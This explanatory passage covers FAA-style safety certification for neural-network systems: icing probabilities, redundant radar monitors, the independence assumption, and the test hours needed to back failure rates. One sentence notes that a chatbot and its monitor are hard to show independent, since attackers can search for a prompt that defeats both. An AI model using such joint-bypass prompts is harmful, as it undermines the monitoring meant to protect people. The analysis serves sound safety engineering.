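Manufacturers can sometimes factor in how rarely a hazardous condition occurs. The FAA lets them assume that an aircraft meets icing from unusually large supercooled drops at a rate of 10⁻² per flight hour. If a failure is dangerous only in such icing, its probability could be as high as 10⁻⁷. But the icing and the failure must be independent, and they are not if ice on the camera confuses the network. The agency also generally rejects designs in which a single failure combined with bad conditions leads to catastrophe. Manufacturers also cannot lower the calculated risk of landing by averaging it over a long flight.

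Redundancy could reduce the testing needed more than any other method. Suppose the network fails once in 10,000 uses, and a radar monitor that can also stop the landing fails once in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a billion uses, and 330,000 tests are enough to support the two separate rates. Without assuming independence, engineers would have to test the monitor on 300,000 cases where the network has failed, which would take 3 billion uses to produce, so the entire reduction in testing depends on that assumption. If heavy rain makes the monitor fail in just 1 percent of the network's failures, both fail together at least once in a million uses.

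The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers have to look for shared causes, including design errors and sensors that supply several systems. Independence would be hard to show for two networks trained on the same images. It is easier to show for a camera paired with radar that uses conventional software. It is harder for a chatbot and its monitor, because attackers can search for a prompt that defeats both.

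A monitor can also break without anyone noticing. Under the FAA's calculation, the part it monitors may fail about once in a million flight hours if the monitor is broken at most a thousandth of the time. A monitor that breaks once in a million hours meets this condition if mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The network would then need to run for 3 million hours without a failure to show that it meets this limit, which would take 1,000 copies 125 days of running day and night. But the calculation assumes that a working monitor catches every network error, and maintenance checks will not reveal a blind spot in the monitor's design.
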